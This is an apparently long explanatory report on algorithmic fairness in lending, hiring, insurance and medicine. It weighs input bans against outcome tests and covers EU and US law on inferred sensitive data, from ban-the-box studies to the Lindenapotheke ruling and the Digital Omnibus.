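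To test the different approaches, she combined real mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston with simulated defaults. She simulated the defaults by modelling which applications lenders had refused and scaling the results to match public default statistics. A machine-learning algorithm then used these data to price loans for a hypothetical lender. Because the simulated defaults partly reproduce lenders' past judgements, the exercise is better at showing how input rules can fail than at measuring disparities in a real market.

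Gillis wants regulators to test a model's outcomes instead, even in disparate treatment cases, where the law has traditionally avoided looking at outcomes. They would check whether similar borrowers get similar prices and whether a new model widens the gaps compared with the lender's existing method. This would catch the problem with short credit files. But someone still has to decide which borrowers count as similar, which means judging which inputs are legitimate reasons for a different price.

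### Blind models with equal outcomes

Some methods train a model to select equal shares of each group. Developers use the protected attribute in training to penalise unequal results, but the finished model does not receive it. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows how this approach can go wrong.

Researchers created 2,000 artificial job candidates whose chances of being hired had depended only on work experience. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, so an ordinary model chose far more men. The data also included hair length, which had not affected past hiring but differed between men and women. When the researchers trained a blind model to select similar shares of women and men, it gave weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary model had accepted,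 and accepted some long-haired men whom that model had rejected.

The most accurate way to equalise hiring rates is to set separate experience thresholds for men and women. The employer then adds the most promising women it had rejected and removes the least promising men it had accepted. To do this, it must use each candidate's sex when making decisions. Lipton and colleagues prove that no rule blind to sex can be more accurate at the same hiring rates. They also warn that developers of blind models would have a reason to add inputs that reveal the protected attribute but are irrelevant to the job, because these would improve the models' results.

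*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a model may create incentives that worsen the injustice it was meant to correct. If long hair helps someone get a job, for example, women have a reason to conform to a stereotype. Averaging sex out would avoid this problem, because hair length has no predictive power once the training data include both sex and experience, but it would not equalise hiring rates, since the difference in experience would remain.

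### Searching among equally accurate models

Training often involves chance, for example in which records the software samples, so two runs can produce equally accurate models that select different people. A lender can therefore train many models, discard those that are not accurate enough, and use the one with the smallest gap between groups. The lender needs the protected attribute to compare the models, but not to train or use them. US lawyers and researchers call the result a less discriminatory algorithm, after the third step of the disparate impact test.

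Perfect accuracy and equal approval rates conflict when groups repay at different rates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants in group B would repay, and 800 of 1,000 in group A. A lender with perfect foresight would approve those 1,700 people. To equalise approval rates, it could reject 100 applicants from group B who would repay, about 6 per cent of the 1,700. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that this conflict affects only models that are already extremely accurate. For any less accurate model, there is a rule that is at least as accurate and approves both groups at the same rate. Finding that rule may be impossible in practice, because the proof assumes that the lender already knows who will repay.

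Training more models in search of a less discriminatory one eventually stops being worthwhile. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop. The company decides how much a reduction in the gap between groups is worth relative to the cost of training another model. The method then calculates a statistical upper limit on the expected improvement from another attempt, and the company can stop when that limit is too low to justify the cost. A lender could show a court the calculation as evidence that it had searched properly.

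The researchers tested this with three types of model on public data about income, employment and mortgages. Disparity often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. After about 60 models, each further one improved the result by only hundredths of a percentage point. They estimate that renting servers to train about 4 million models would cost 165 dollars.

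*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to argue that companies should compare different families of models, not only variants of one. Black and colleagues heard of some companies that built thousands of candidate models and accepted a loss of 1 or 2 per cent in performance, and of others that accepted no loss. One vendor had met modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful, while another pointed out that companies let models deteriorate by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining them. It is hard to see why a lender that tolerates that loss for convenience should reject a fairer model over a smaller loss.

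### Do the gains last on new data?

A model can look less discriminatory by luck. Laufer and colleagues checked for this by splitting their data into three parts. They trained models on the first, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on the second, and measured the result on the third. Each full search compared 100 models from a pool of 10,000. They used one large dataset for predicting income and a much smaller one on German credit.

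The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with a typical model from the same search. Usefulness is the rate of correct approvals minus a weighted rate of wrong ones.

| Model and source of variation | Income data, gap | Income data, usefulness | German credit, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
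| Random forest, new random seeds | −0.6 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 | +1.2 | −0.6 |

All four reductions on the income data were statistically significant, and the random forest also became more useful. None of the changes on the German data was significant, partly because there were few records and the initial gap was small. The chosen model was the best of the 100 on new data in only 30 to 73 per cent of searches on the income data, depending on the method, and in less than 2 per cent on the German data. A company that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer, and Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing it for that.

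The same problem affects claimants. Someone who has the records can design a rule that memorises past applicants and looks perfectly accurate and equal, but is useless for future ones. Laufer and colleagues propose that an alternative should count only if people can reasonably expect it to be as accurate and have a significantly smaller gap on new applicants. This is hard to judge when the models come from different families, because a complex model is more likely to have memorised its data.

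*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether a model has an alternative that is no less accurate for either group, no less fair, and better in at least one of these respects. The test accounts for the limited data a regulator has. A negative result does not prove that no such alternative exists, because there may be too little data to detect one.

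Commercial lenders may gain less than these experiments suggest. Hays and colleagues trained on samples of 3,000 records, whereas a lender may have millions. Models trained on more data should differ less from one another, which would leave fewer improvements to find by retraining alone.

### Is it discrimination to use the attribute in training?

In the United States, methods that use race to reduce racial disparities face the legal objection that the developer is still taking race into account. Black and colleagues found that many lenders avoid these methods for fear of disparate treatment claims. Some lenders do not let the people who build a model see the results of its fairness tests. One gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias, but limited how often they could run it in case they used it to infer customers' race.

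Scholars disagree about the objection. Fagan cites Sandra Mayson, who argues that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination, and Jason Bent, who argues that race-aware corrections need the same justification as affirmative action. Kim (2022) replies in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a court should first ask whether a particular method discriminates at all, and should apply the heavy burden of justifying affirmative action only if it does. Kim also rejects the assumption that a model is neutral until someone considers race, because its developers have already made choices about data and goals.

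Her approach makes sense because the methods use race in different ways. Separate thresholds give different results to two applicants who differ only in race, which is plainly different treatment. Averaging gives them the same score. A search uses race only to choose between finished models, and some lenders' legal teams have approved this.

Keeping race out of the finished model is not a complete defence. Lipton and colleagues note that if the other inputs fully reveal race, a model trained to equalise outcomes can treat people exactly as separate thresholds for each race would, and they see no reason for the law to be more lenient towards it. Averaging is easier to defend because it is meant to stop race from affecting the score, rather than to reach a particular result for each group. A search is harder to defend because its purpose is to reduce a disparity, and the Office of Legal Counsel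 objects even to neutral changes meant to alter the racial balance.

The objection is weaker in the UK, whose anti-discrimination law broadly matches that of the EU. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that UK law does not generally forbid a decision-maker to know or consider a protected attribute. A model that includes the attribute to improve accuracy may therefore be lawful if nobody is treated less favourably because of that attribute, though no official guidance covers this for automated decisions. An EU lender that wanted to train a model on ethnic origin would also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

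## What happened when governments forbade an input?

Legislators usually forbid an input rather than ask anyone to adjust a model, and leave employers, insurers or doctors to decide using the remaining information. Because such bans start on a known date, and often in some places before others, researchers can compare decisions made with and without the forbidden fact. Bans on facts about individuals, such as a criminal record, have sometimes hurt people they were meant to help, apparently because employers could still see or guess the applicant's race. Bans on using sex or race itself have had different effects.

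### Criminal records

Many US job applications used to ask applicants to tick a box if they had a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws remove that question from the first stage of hiring but usually let the employer check records later. By 2021, 37 states and 150 cities and counties had some version of these laws. Supporters hoped the laws would also help Black men, who are more likely than white men to have a record.

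Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, tested this by sending about 15,000 fictitious online job applications to shops, restaurants and similar businesses in New Jersey and New York City. They sent some before and some after each place's law took effect in 2015. The fictitious applicants were men aged 21 or 22, in pairs with one typically Black name and one typically white name. The researchers randomly varied whether each man had a felony conviction. Employers that had never asked about convictions served as a comparison group.

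Before the bans, employers that asked about convictions called back 63 per cent more applicants without a record than with one. Race made little difference, as white applicants received only 7 per cent more callbacks than Black applicants. After the bans that gap grew to 43 per cent, according to the published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. The 2016 draft gives the callback rates at the affected employers:

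| Applicant | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with a conviction | 8.4% | 11% |
| White, with a conviction | 8.8% | 15% |
| Black, no conviction | 12.7% | 11% |
| White, no conviction | 13.8% | 15% |

Callback rates also rose by 1.3 percentage points at employers that had never asked about convictions. With that rise subtracted, callback rates increased by 4.9 points for white men with convictions and 1.3 points for Black men with convictions, and fell by 3.0 points for Black men without convictions. Using the actual conviction rates of young men without degrees, Agan and Starr estimated that these changes would lower callback rates by 1.7 points for Black men overall and raise them by 1.1 points for white men.

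The employers' guesses about who had a conviction seem to have been inaccurate as well as unfair. In a national survey, 29.4 per cent of young Black men without degrees had a conviction, compared with 24.7 per cent of white men. Whether an applicant had a high school diploma or had passed the GED, an equivalency exam, was a much better clue. Among young men without degrees, 43 per cent of those with a GED had a conviction by the age of 25, compared with 18 per cent of those with a diploma. The applications showed which credential each man had, but employers gave it no significant weight before or after the ban.

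In *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) measured employment rather than callbacks, using a monthly government survey from 2004 to 2014. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points after a ban-the-box law took effect. Employment among similar Hispanic men fell by an estimated 2.3 points, with weaker statistical support. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job, which suggests that employers were avoiding the group most likely to have been in prison recently, rather than Black workers in general.

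Later studies have weakened this finding. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected mistakes in how the earlier work had recorded the laws. The result from the monthly survey hardly changed, but a much larger survey now showed no significant effect. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the monthly data to 2019 and found no significant effect over the whole period. They found a fall of 3 to 4 points up to 2014, but it came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws appeared to cut young Black men's employment by about 10 points, which is hard to believe because only about 2 per cent of the sample held such jobs. Kaestner and Wang also warn that their data could miss a modest effect.

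The laws may also have changed less than their text suggests. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey of the Minneapolis area in which 21 per cent of businesses still asked the forbidden question in 2016. Results for people with convictions differ too. Craigie's *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020) found that the laws raised their chance of a public job by about 30 per cent, with no sign of discrimination against young minority men. Rose's *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* found that a 2013 Seattle law made almost no difference to people with convictions.

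These findings can be reconciled. The applications went to private chains, while most laws before 2014 covered only public employers, which may follow anti-discrimination law more closely. The evidence is strong that the bans widened the racial gap in callbacks at such chains, but not that they reduced Black men's employment across the country.

### Credit reports

Eleven US states have restricted employers' use of credit reports, with exceptions for jobs such as those in finance. *No More Credit Score* (Clifford and Shoag, 2016) compared neighbourhoods by average credit score. After a ban, employment rose by 1.9 to 3.3 per cent where the average was below 620 and fell, in relative terms, where it was between 630 and 650. The paper also examined 74 million online job advertisements and found that employers in low-score areas had begun to ask more often for degrees and work experience. Unemployment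 among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to white people.

*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that the bans had a larger effect, reducing the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points. Black workers who were hired also became 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily, which suggests that employers were choosing less well.

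Bans on employer credit checks helped some of the people they were meant to help. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, studied unemployed people who had recently failed to meet essential expenses and therefore probably had poor credit reports. Their job-finding rate rose by about 28 per cent, and they found work roughly seven weeks sooner. The study found no significant change for everyone else, though it could not exclude small losses that would cancel out the gain. It had too few Black job-seekers in the relevant states to test the racial effect.

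Both results can be true because a ban helps applicants with bad credit reports and hurts those with good ones. Black applicants with good reports may have had few other ways to convince an employer. Some jobs may also have disappeared. Cortes, Glover and Tasci (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, estimate that vacancies fell by 5.5 per cent in the occupations the bans covered.

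### Why a missing fact increases the weight of group averages

Clifford and Shoag explain the harm with a simple model. An employer wants to hire anyone whose ability exceeds some level, but sees only a credit report, which measures ability imperfectly, and the applicant's group. Its best estimate is a weighted average:

expected ability = w × report + (1 − w) × group average, where w = σ² / (σ² + γ²)

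Here σ² is how much ability varies within a group and γ² is how much noise the report contains. A precise report has little noise, so w is close to 1 and the group hardly matters. Without a report, w is 0 and the employer has only the group average to go on.

Suppose w is one half, group A averages 55, group B averages 45, and the employer hires anyone with an expected ability above 50. An applicant from B with a report of 60 has an expected ability of 52.5 and gets the job. An applicant from A with a report of 40 has an expected ability of 47.5 and does not. If a law bans the report, each applicant's expected ability becomes their group's average. The employer then hires everyone from A and nobody from B, even though the ban seemed likely to help B, whose reports were worse on average.

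In practice employers have other evidence, such as interviews, so Bartik and Nelson compare the precision of the banned information with that of the remaining evidence. They estimate that the noise in other screening tools has a standard deviation about 60 per cent higher for Black job-seekers than for white ones. Suppose, for example, that both groups have the same average ability, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group, and that interview noise has a standard deviation of 10 for white applicants and 16 for Black applicants. An interview score 20 points above average would then raise the employer's estimate of ability by 10 points for a white applicant but only 5.6 for a Black one. Strong Black candidates therefore find it harder to stand out, and they lose more when a law removes a signal clearer than interviews.

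Studies in which employers gained information support the same conclusion. Doleac and Hansen cite Abigail Wozniak's finding that drug testing raised Black employment by 7 to 30 per cent, probably because employers had overestimated Black applicants' drug use. They also describe a national company that introduced a personality test. Minority applicants scored lower on it, but the racial make-up of the company's staff did not change, and its new hires were more productive.

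This mechanism requires the employer to know or guess the applicant's group. An employer that can do neither must rely on the average for all applicants, so removing the report cannot lead it to favour one group over the other in this way. The EU's ban on sex-based insurance prices removed group membership itself as an input.

### Sex in insurance prices

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but Article 5(2) let member states permit different premiums where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights recounts that the Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that used this exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), case C-236/09, the EU Court of Justice struck down the exemption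 from 21 December 2012.

The Court reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums and therefore treated men and women as comparable. It held that an exemption with no end date worked against that aim and was incompatible with the bans on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Court did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong. It also left the moral dispute about sex and risk largely unaddressed, because it took the comparability of men and women from the legislators' text.

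In car insurance, young women had the most to lose from the ban. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) analysed about 36,000 liability policies that a German insurer had sold to individual drivers in 2011, before the ban, in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* Men aged 21 to 25 paid 129 euros a year more than women with otherwise identical policies. There was almost no difference between the ages of 26 and 65, and among drivers aged 71 to 75 women paid 37 euros more than men. The ban should therefore have raised prices for young women and old men and lowered them for young men and old women.

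Average car premiums for men and women in the UK did not become equal. The comparison site Confused.com put the difference at £27 just after the ban, according to Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*. This is weak evidence of how insurers responded, since men and women differ in how much they drive and in what cars. A legal comment published by Newcastle University (2016) rejected the claim that the Court had used the Charter to make women's insurance more expensive, but accepted that the ruling may have led insurers to adjust some prices.

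Aseervatham and colleagues tested whether other inputs could replace sex by simulating two kinds of unisex price from the 2011 data, one that dropped sex from the formula and one that used Pope and Sydnor's method of averaging it out. The two prices were almost identical for middle-aged drivers, so other inputs did little to stand in for sex in that group. They differed for young and old drivers, and most for young women. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power and women's 59, so a formula without sex can recover some of the old price difference by charging more for power. Letting the effect of engine power vary with age made it a stronger proxy. Because these prices were simulated, they show what insurers could do by dropping sex from the formula but not what they actually did.

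There is less evidence from real quotes. Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared UK car insurance quotes from before and after the ban and found that young drivers in male-dominated occupations had become more expensive to insure relative to those in female-dominated ones. The formula for blind predictions implies that this can happen without any insurer intending it. European Commission guidelines allow inputs that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". The law firm Pinsent Masons warned insurers that charging builders more could still be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men, and that using shoe size as a stand-in for sex would be unlawful.

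Customers adjusted too. In Germany, where some people can choose between statutory and private health insurance, private insurers had to stop pricing by sex. *The effect of a ban on gender-based pricing on risk selection* (2020) reports that women then became more likely, relative to men, to switch to private cover. Because women have higher health costs on average, this made the private pool more expensive to insure and the statutory pool cheaper.

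### Race in the kidney-function formula

Doctors use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. A formula that US laboratories widely used from 2009 multiplied this estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. A result below 60 for three months normally counts as chronic kidney disease, and a US patient who is not on dialysis can start to collect waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9 and could not yet start collecting waiting time.

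In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function without race. The old formula, which included race, overestimated function by 3.7 points in Black participants and by 0.5 in others. When Lesley Inker and colleagues removed its race multiplier, it underestimated Black participants' function by a median of 7.1 points. They then fitted a new formula to data from Black and non-Black participants together, which underestimated function by 3.6 points in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The error for Black patients stayed about the same size, but it now hastens care instead of delaying it. Estimates for other patients became less accurate and somewhat too optimistic.

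For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the old formula gives 65 if he is Black and 56 if he is not. The new formula gives 59 either way, so the Black patient now falls below the threshold for kidney disease. A white man of the same age with a level of 1.35 goes from 59 to 62 and may lose the diagnosis. The new formula raised the estimated share of Black people with chronic kidney disease and left the estimated share among others similar or lower. More diagnoses bring earlier treatment, but a lower estimate can also lead doctors to reduce a drug dose or turn down a potential kidney donor.

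Measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, reduced the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment. When Inker and colleagues added it to the formula without race, the formula became more accurate and its errors differed less between the groups. Laboratories can get the cystatin C test, but it costs more than the creatinine test.

The organisation that runs the US transplant system barred formulas with a race multiplier in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to look for Black patients on the waiting list who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier, and to credit them with the lost time. By mid-March 2024, according to the Associated Press, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time. Waiting time strongly affects who receives a kidney, so these patients moved ahead of others. The correction addressed past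 harm that the ban alone would have left in place, but hospitals could make it only because they knew which patients were Black.

### Which bans helped the intended group?

| Forbidden fact | Who or what decided | What remained | Main effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Mostly people | Names, education, work history | White men with records gained callbacks, Black men without records lost them; effect on employment disputed |
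| Credit report | Mostly people | Interviews, education, experience | People in financial distress found work sooner; Black job-seekers did worse |
| Sex | Pricing models | Age, car, mileage, occupation | Direct price differences ended; proxies could restore part of them for young and old drivers |
| Race | A fixed formula | Creatinine, age, sex | More diagnoses and earlier waiting time for Black patients |

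The bans differed most clearly in whether they removed information about an individual or a group label. Without a conviction record or credit report, employers could judge an applicant by her group instead. Removing group labels, such as sex in insurance and race in the kidney formula, pushed decisions towards an average across groups, except where proxies reintroduced the label. A ban on individual information is therefore most dangerous when the group label stays visible and the other evidence is poor. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* mentions hiding applicants' names as a possible remedy, but notes that nobody had tested its effects in the United States.

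Monitoring may also matter. The transplant system reviewed the results of its old formula patient by patient and corrected them. Kaestner and Wang point out that enforcement of ban-the-box laws depends mainly on applicants who notice a violation, and a Black applicant who gets no call cannot know that an identical white applicant got one. But four cases cannot show how much each difference contributed, because the kidney formula differs from the hiring bans in every respect at once. Experts designed its replacement, tested it on both groups and then checked who had lost out.

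The hiring results apply only partly to models. Like a manager, a model that loses access to criminal records will shift weight to whatever correlates with them, and it will do so more thoroughly. But if it learns from accurate conviction records, it should give a GED far more weight than race, because the GED is the better predictor. That would spare some Black applicants from an exaggerated stereotype and shift the burden to people with a GED, whether or not they have a record. A model trained on managers' past callbacks could instead learn the managers' exaggerated stereotype, even if race were not an input.

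## Is a guessed sensitive attribute protected like a disclosed one?

A ban on using health data achieves little if a company can guess who is ill and act on the guess. But a law that protected every fact that someone could use to guess an illness would cover most of what companies know about their customers. The EU Court of Justice has moved towards the broader protection, while the UK regulator and several US states look mainly at whether a company makes or uses such a guess.

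Suppose an online supermarket has 100,000 customers, 6,000 of whom have diabetes, and has never asked any of them about their health. It buys a model from a data company and runs it on its purchase records, and the model marks 5,000 customers' files "diabetes, 70 per cent". That figure is accurate, since 3,500 of those customers have diabetes and 1,500 do not.

### When should protection begin?

The law could protect the purchase records as soon as they make the inference possible. Customers would be protected before anyone misused their data, but the supermarket would have to handle grocery orders like medical files even if it had never bought the model. If protection instead depended on an intention to infer, the orders would remain ordinary data until the supermarket ran the model. But intentions are hard to prove, and a model that predicts something else, such as loan default, can use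 information about health without anyone intending it.

A test based on accuracy would have perverse results. If only guesses that were at least 90 per cent certain counted as health data, the rules would not cover the supermarket's label. The company would then have a reason not to improve its model, and the 1,500 customers with a false label would have no protection against it.

The law could also protect the guess only once somebody uses it, for instance when the supermarket sells the labels to a life insurer. This targets the most obvious harm, but it would let the supermarket keep a list of 5,000 probable diabetics that a hacker could steal or an employee could search for a neighbour's name.

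### A partner's name

The Court of Justice addressed the question in *OT*, *Case C-184/20*, in August 2022. Lithuania required public officials and the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published the declarations online. These included information about each person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner", according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The head of one such body had not filed a declaration and challenged the commission's decision on the matter. The form did not ask about sexual orientation, but anyone could infer it from the declaration of a man who named a male partner.

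The Court held that publishing data likely to disclose someone's sexual orientation indirectly is processing special category data. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, opinions or beliefs, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. As the law firm Wiggin explains, the Court refused to read this difference in wording as meaning that indirect disclosure counts only for the first group, because that would distinguish between types of sensitive data and would not fit the regulation as a whole. Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, who had advised the Court on the case, reached the same conclusion.

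After *OT*, facts that people can deduce can have the same protection as disclosed facts. But the deduction in that case was simple and nearly certain, so the judgment did not settle whether the same protection applies when a company can only guess.

### Visits to websites

In July 2023 the Court went further in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21). Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop combining users' accounts with data about their visits to other websites unless the users voluntarily consented. It argued that Facebook was abusing its strong market position, and it used GDPR compliance as the test for abuse (datenrecht.ch). The websites included gay dating sites, political parties' pages and health sites (IAPP, *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms*).

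The Court held that collecting data about such visits, linking them to an account and using them is special category processing if it can reveal a listed fact about the user or anyone else (*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, as reproduced by the EU's fundamental rights agency). Someone who reads about dementia because her father has it may therefore reveal health data about him. Visiting a website does not make the information "manifestly public", so Facebook could not rely on the exception for data that people have published themselves.

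Two other parts of the judgment matter more for guesses. The law firm Fieldfisher points out in *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* that the prohibition applies whatever the company's purpose and whether or not the information is correct. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive.

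Advocate General Athanasios Rantos proposed a narrower test, under which data would count as sensitive only if it allowed users to be profiled by a sensitive category. One visit to a political party's website, perhaps out of curiosity, might not be enough. The Court did not adopt this condition and left the German court to decide which visits revealed sensitive facts. Barczentewicz objects in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case Part 2* that the Court gave little guidance on how to decide.

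### Orders of non-prescription medicines

The Court dealt with uncertain inferences in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), decided in October 2024. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competing pharmacist sued him for processing customers' health data without their explicit consent. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke* identifies two questions: whether the orders were health data, and whether national law could let a competitor sue over a breach of data protection law.

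Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised that the orders were not health data, as Fratini (2024) reports. People buy painkillers for relatives or to keep in a cupboard, so an order supports only a hypothetical conclusion about the buyer's own health, and Szpunar would have required more certainty.

The Court disagreed because an order links a medicine, and therefore the conditions it treats, to a person with a name and address. According to the judgment, quoted in Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, the order is health data even if the medicine is intended for the customer "only with a certain degree of probability". The Court also ruled that national law may allow competitors to sue, which gives companies a reason to look for each other's mistakes. Pharmacies can still sell medicines online, but they need one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent.

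Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Using data protection law to fight data related anticompetitive conduct* (2024) calls the result a "probabilities test", but the Court set no numerical threshold, and it is unclear how far the test reaches beyond products with a medical purpose. The supermarket's label clearly falls under Article 9 because it is a statement about someone's health, and after *Meta* this holds even for the 1,500 customers for whom the label is false. The status of the underlying grocery orders is much less clear. Sugar-free biscuits may, together with other purchases, predict diabetes better than a packet of painkillers predicts a headache, but they are not a medicine.

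The Court also has not decided whether data count as health data when someone other than their holder can make the inference. The data company can infer diabetes from the orders, but a corner shop with identical records cannot. If the orders are health data for both, the shop may be breaking the law because of a model it does not know about. If they are health data only for the data company, their status can change when someone sells a copy or buys better software.

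### If every clue is sensitive, is anything ordinary?

Critics of the broad reading can turn it into a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that a principle must be wrong because it has an unacceptable consequence:

1. Data from which someone can infer a listed fact are special category data.
2. The inference need only be probable. Nobody has to intend it, and it may be false.
3. With modern software, ordinary records such as names, addresses, purchases and photographs support probable inferences about health, origin, beliefs or sexual orientation.
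4. Nearly all personal data are therefore special category data.
5. Article 9 was meant to give a few kinds of data more protection than the rest, so one of the earlier steps must be wrong.

Experiments on predicting traits support the third step, and Solove makes much the same argument against having lists of sensitive data at all. But treating all data that could reveal a sensitive trait as sensitive would have strange consequences. A plumber might need his customers' explicit consent to write their names in his address book, because surnames can suggest ethnic origin. If people had to consent to everything, they would also be less careful when a company asked for something dangerous.

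A defender of the Court can accept the fourth step and reply that the world has changed while the law has stayed the same. If grocery orders disclose illnesses, they deserve the same protection as other health data. This is a fair answer to a data company with millions of files, but a poor one to the plumber.

A better reply questions the first two steps. All three judgments concerned data with a specific link to a listed fact, namely a partner's name, a website about a sensitive subject, or a medicine for a condition, rather than a weak statistical pattern. Suppose 6 per cent of the supermarket's customers have diabetes, compared with 7 per cent of those who buy wholemeal bread and 85 per cent of those who buy blood-sugar test strips. A court could hold that the test strips reveal something about a customer's health and the bread does not. Most single purchases would then fall outside Article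 9. The reply works less well for combinations, because a year of purchases, each as weakly linked to diabetes as the bread, may together predict it as well as the test strips do.

The UK regulator has another way of avoiding the absurd result. Its guidance focuses on whether an organisation deliberately draws an inference or treats people differently because of it. Many surnames are associated with an ethnic group or religion, but under the guidance a list of names is not automatically special category data. A company that picks out certain surnames to advertise to one ethnic group, however, is processing special category data, even though some of its guesses will be wrong. The *OT* judgment came after Brexit, as Panopticon's *Lawful processing conditions and special category data in the CJEU* (2022) notes, so UK courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

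Under the UK approach, the plumber can keep his address book and the supermarket needs an Article 9 exception for its diabetes labels. The approach works less well for a lender whose model gives lower scores to people who buy test strips, because past buyers defaulted more often. The lender treats probable diabetics worse, but no employee or program has inferred that anyone has diabetes. If "treating people differently because of an inference" requires someone to have made the inference, the lender doesn't need an exception. The Court's reading would cover the lender, since records of test strip purchases are probably health data however the model uses them.

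### An exception for AI development

An early draft of the Digital Omnibus, the EU's pending package of data law amendments, could have reversed the three judgments. The draft, which leaked in early November 2025, would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a listed fact. The Commission dropped this limit before it published the proposal, but kept a new exception to Article 9 for special category data that remain incidentally in an AI system or its training material.

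The May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), narrowed that exception. The exception would not apply if the developer needs the special category data for its purpose. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that it would also exclude data that users enter in prompts. Developers would have to check regularly that their safeguards work and document the results.

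Latvia objected, in comments that the Council of the EU circulated, that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. In June, the Council's presidency made a similar argument in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), but against an article on relying on legitimate interests, one of the GDPR's ordinary legal bases, to develop AI. The presidency wanted to mention this use of legitimate interests only in the preamble, but it kept the exception for sensitive data.

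The Council's position of 21 October 2026, which is not yet law, includes both. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that companies would still have to erase such data or, where erasure is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. A separate article would allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and people could object to any use of their data for AI, whatever its legal basis.

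The exception would not cover the supermarket's diabetes model, because its purpose is to infer a health condition. It might cover a model that predicts delivery times and was trained on data that included some orders for medicine. A lender that uses pharmacy purchases to train a model that predicts loan defaults is a harder case, because the lender may not know why the purchases improve the predictions. If they help because they indicate illness, their sensitive content is no longer incidental, and the lender would have to stop the model from using it.

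### Inferences in US state privacy laws

California's privacy act counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that a company must disclose such inferences to a consumer who asks for her data, even if the company generated them itself or based them on public records. The company does not have to reveal its formula if that is a trade secret. The supermarket's customer could therefore learn that her file records "diabetes, 70 per cent", but not how the model calculated it.

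A consumer who has seen the label a model gave her may not be able to have it deleted, because the California act's general right to deletion covers only information that the company collected from her. She can tell the company to limit its use of sensitive information, but this right does not apply to data that the company collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about her. California's test here therefore depends on what the company intends, much as the UK regulator's does.

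Under Colorado's privacy rules, a company makes a "sensitive data inference" when it uses personal data to infer, for example, a person's health condition, religion or sexual orientation. The company generally needs consent. For adults, it does not need consent if the purpose is obvious from the context, it does not share the data or use them for anything else, and it deletes both the data and the inference within 24 hours.

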